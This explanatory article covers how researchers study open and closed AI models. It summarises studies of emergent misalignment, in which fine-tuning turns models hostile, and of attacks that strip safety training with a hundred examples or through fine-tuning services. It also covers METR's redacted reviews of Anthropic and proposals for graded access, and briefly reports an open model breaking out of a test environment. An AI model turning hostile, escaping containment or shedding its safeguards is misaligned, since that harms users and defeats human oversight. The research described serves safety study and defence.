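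*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a later experiment on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers had already extracted a pattern for honesty from the original model, and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations cut the rate to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method. The repair was only partial, but it is evidence that the pattern survived the fine-tuning.

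OpenAI's staff could study the closed model where the effect first appeared. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into a very large number of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text, and compared them before and after the fine-tuning that caused the misalignment. Strengthening the feature that mattered most, which they called the "toxic persona", produced misaligned answers in the original model, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. In the training data, this feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Further training on about 120 examples of good code brought a misaligned model back to normal.

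Outsiders can't check this work on GPT-4o because they have neither its weights nor its data. They can compare it with the Qwen study, which used open models and reached a similar conclusion by a different method in the same month, so they don't have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training

OpenAI's link between the feature and villains' quotations suggests, but doesn't prove, that the quotations caused the problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before the bad fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. This held for both the version that had only learned to predict text and the version trained to follow instructions. Some of the variation between questions therefore seems to come from the earliest and most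 expensive stage of training. Outsiders need the earlier copies of a model to see this, and they don't have them if the developer sells only the finished one.

A stronger test is to change the data and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for a related question in *Alignment Pretraining*, training models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding more text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices in their tests from 45% to 9%.

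*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to biological weapons. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, wanted to know whether a developer could publish weights that stay safe after someone tampers with them. They picked out documents with a list of suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

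Next they attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models given safeguards at the end of training. They also did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the request or the model found it with a search tool.

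This study needed more than open weights. It needed two models that differed only in their training data, and somebody had to pay for the chips to train both. The cost also kept the models small, which leaves some doubt about whether the result holds at larger scale. The nearest comparison is Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test by less than ten points. But that tested a different subject, and Moonshot's filter had to leave in the general coding material that hacking draws on.

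### What outsiders get for closed models

Some developers of closed models give researchers API credits. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has given up to $1,000 per project, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for safety work. Credits pay for requests, so they help with the work in the first row of the table above. If the developer also offers a fine-tuning service, researchers can do the work in the second row.

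Researchers who test safeguards also risk breaking a company's terms of service, because they do much the same things as an attacker. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts probably matters more from day to day, since a suspension ends the project. A researcher who has downloaded a model doesn't need either promise to keep running it.

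A few organisations get much closer access to models by agreement with the developers. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

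### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's three reviews of Anthropic, published in autumn 2026, show what an outsider can learn by agreement with a developer and how much of that the public can read.

The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.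 Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

METR had much better access for the other two reviews, which it published on 5 November. They concern how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix faults. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and time with the researchers who understood them. METR conducted about 15 interviews. It did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's records rather than running its own tests.

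METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based the estimate partly on an index of many test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Brinsa, other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well.

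METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on them. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a "road map" for competitors.

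McCandlish's reason is plausible, because a recipe for faster AI research could speed up the competition that worries safety researchers. But the same reason would justify withholding almost anything useful about how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, decides what to withhold. A body with no stake in the decision, such as a government testing institute, could check whether each omission was necessary.

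Even so, the access changed what the public knows. In its August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models. Nobody could have discovered any of this through an API or from Claude's weights.

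The October review, which had narrow access, was published without cuts, while the November assessment had most of its best evidence cut. If that pattern holds, deeper access will give the public better conclusions but make them harder to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, gives a reason to worry about this. Researchers still have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. She thinks a field at that stage needs many people to debate the evidence in public before it can rely on a few people's private judgement.

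### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since given a METR team access close to an employee's, under better terms it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers and office space, but can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can still require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

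Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which helped to test gpt-oss, is at that level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how to fund them.

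The company still chooses its examiners. Experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a great deal of control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. An outside body could instead define levels of assurance for reviews. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework with four such levels from AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. The levels would let readers tell a light review from a deep one. That would have helped in October and November, when reviews under METR's name were based on very different amounts of evidence.

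### Whether findings from open models carry over

Open models are only about three months behind the best closed models on sale, but safety researchers rarely study the best open ones. The open models in the emergent misalignment studies had between half a billion and 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and needs a rack of expensive chips. Research into the causes of a behaviour lags furthest behind, because the models released with their training data are among the weakest. Shared machines can solve some of these problems. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, hosts large open models and lets researchers inspect and alter their activations remotely.

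The emergent misalignment studies are a fair test of whether results carry over between open and closed models, since they covered both. Both showed the effect, and a pattern in the activations controlled much of it in each, but the size of the effect differed. After training on the same flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers four times as often as the open Qwen model, so anyone who tested only Qwen would have badly underestimated the problem. It seems reasonable to use open models to work out how a behavior arises, but to measure how often it occurs in the model people actually use.

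Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. This was a stronger objection to relying on open models for safety research in 2025 than it is now, because Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has broken out of a test environment. But studying open models could not have answered METR's question about Anthropic's research, because the answer depended on how Anthropic uses models it hasn't released.

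### The same access removes safeguards

An attacker can do anything with a model's weights that a researcher can. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects studies in which researchers cheaply removed safety training, in one case with roughly a hundred examples. In another, researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, the kind of access that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, the provider of a fine-tuning service can notice what a customer is doing and cut them off.

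Publishing a method for producing emergent misalignment probably gives attackers little help. A model that turns hostile at random is less useful to a criminal than one that obeys, and people already know how to make an obedient model. This kind of research also produces defences. *Deep Ignorance* gave developers of open models a safeguard that is much harder to remove than the usual ones, and the researchers could test it only by attacking the weights.

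These benefits don't require every strong model to be open, since researchers got them from small models. But this conflicts with the complaint that we can learn too little about strong models from small ones. Researchers can learn more from open models that are closer to the frontier, and attackers can do more with them. Proposals for graded access aim to give the weights, or something close to them, only to researchers.

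### Proposals for graded access

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), argued that developers should open a model only once they have credible evidence that its risks are under control. Toh and Jain go further and would have regulators decide who may use which models. They propose three tiers:

- Tier 1 is for learning. Its models are deliberately limited, and anyone can download them.
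- Tier 2 is for research and development. Users register, and the checks on them tighten as the models get stronger.
- Tier 3 is for frontier models. Vetted organisations use them under recorded agreements, and nobody publishes the weights.

An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. If these point to different tiers, the highest would apply. For example, an open coding model's moderate test scores would suggest Tier 2, but if it works unsupervised for hours and can act on outside systems, its autonomy would push it towards Tier 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo would probably be in Tier 3 too, and their developers have already published both.

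Under the proposal, outside researchers would therefore lose the strongest models whose internals they can now study. Toh and Jain want auditors and people who test safeguards to have structured access in both upper tiers, but their scheme lists safety and alignment research as a purpose of Tier 2, whose models are below the frontier by definition. If Tier 3 access means an ordinary API, researchers will be able to do little more than test frontier models' behaviour. To study the internals, they would need a service that also lets them read and change activations, or a secure site where they can work on the weights.

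Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for the consultancy Concordia AI and for Z.ai, discuss what a developer should do before publishing weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and therefore to treat a given level of ability as more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one. Developers would simulate that attacker before release, much as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss. An outside check on the method is valuable because the developer wants to publish. METR gave OpenAI recommendations on the gpt-oss experiments and later published a summary of them.

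The framework's four factors are where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society can absorb the harm. For instance, a model that helps design a pathogen is less dangerous if companies that make DNA screen their orders. But weights cross borders freely, so the level of protection that matters is the one in the least prepared country.

The result puts each model in one of three zones. Developers publish the weights of green models and hold back red ones. They release yellow models in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers or an API, while they assess the risk. The framework cites Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. That stage lasted less than two weeks, and it protected people only if a bad result could have stopped the release.

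Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of losing control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Emergent misalignment is a reason to doubt this. Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples can turn a well-behaved model hostile, accidentally or deliberately, and the developer of an open model won't be there to notice. Tse and colleagues do accept that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and they promise to add loss of control if the evidence changes. A good way to look for such evidence would be to measure how often fine-tuned models shared on Hugging Face behave worse than the originals. Anyone could do this, because the weights are public.
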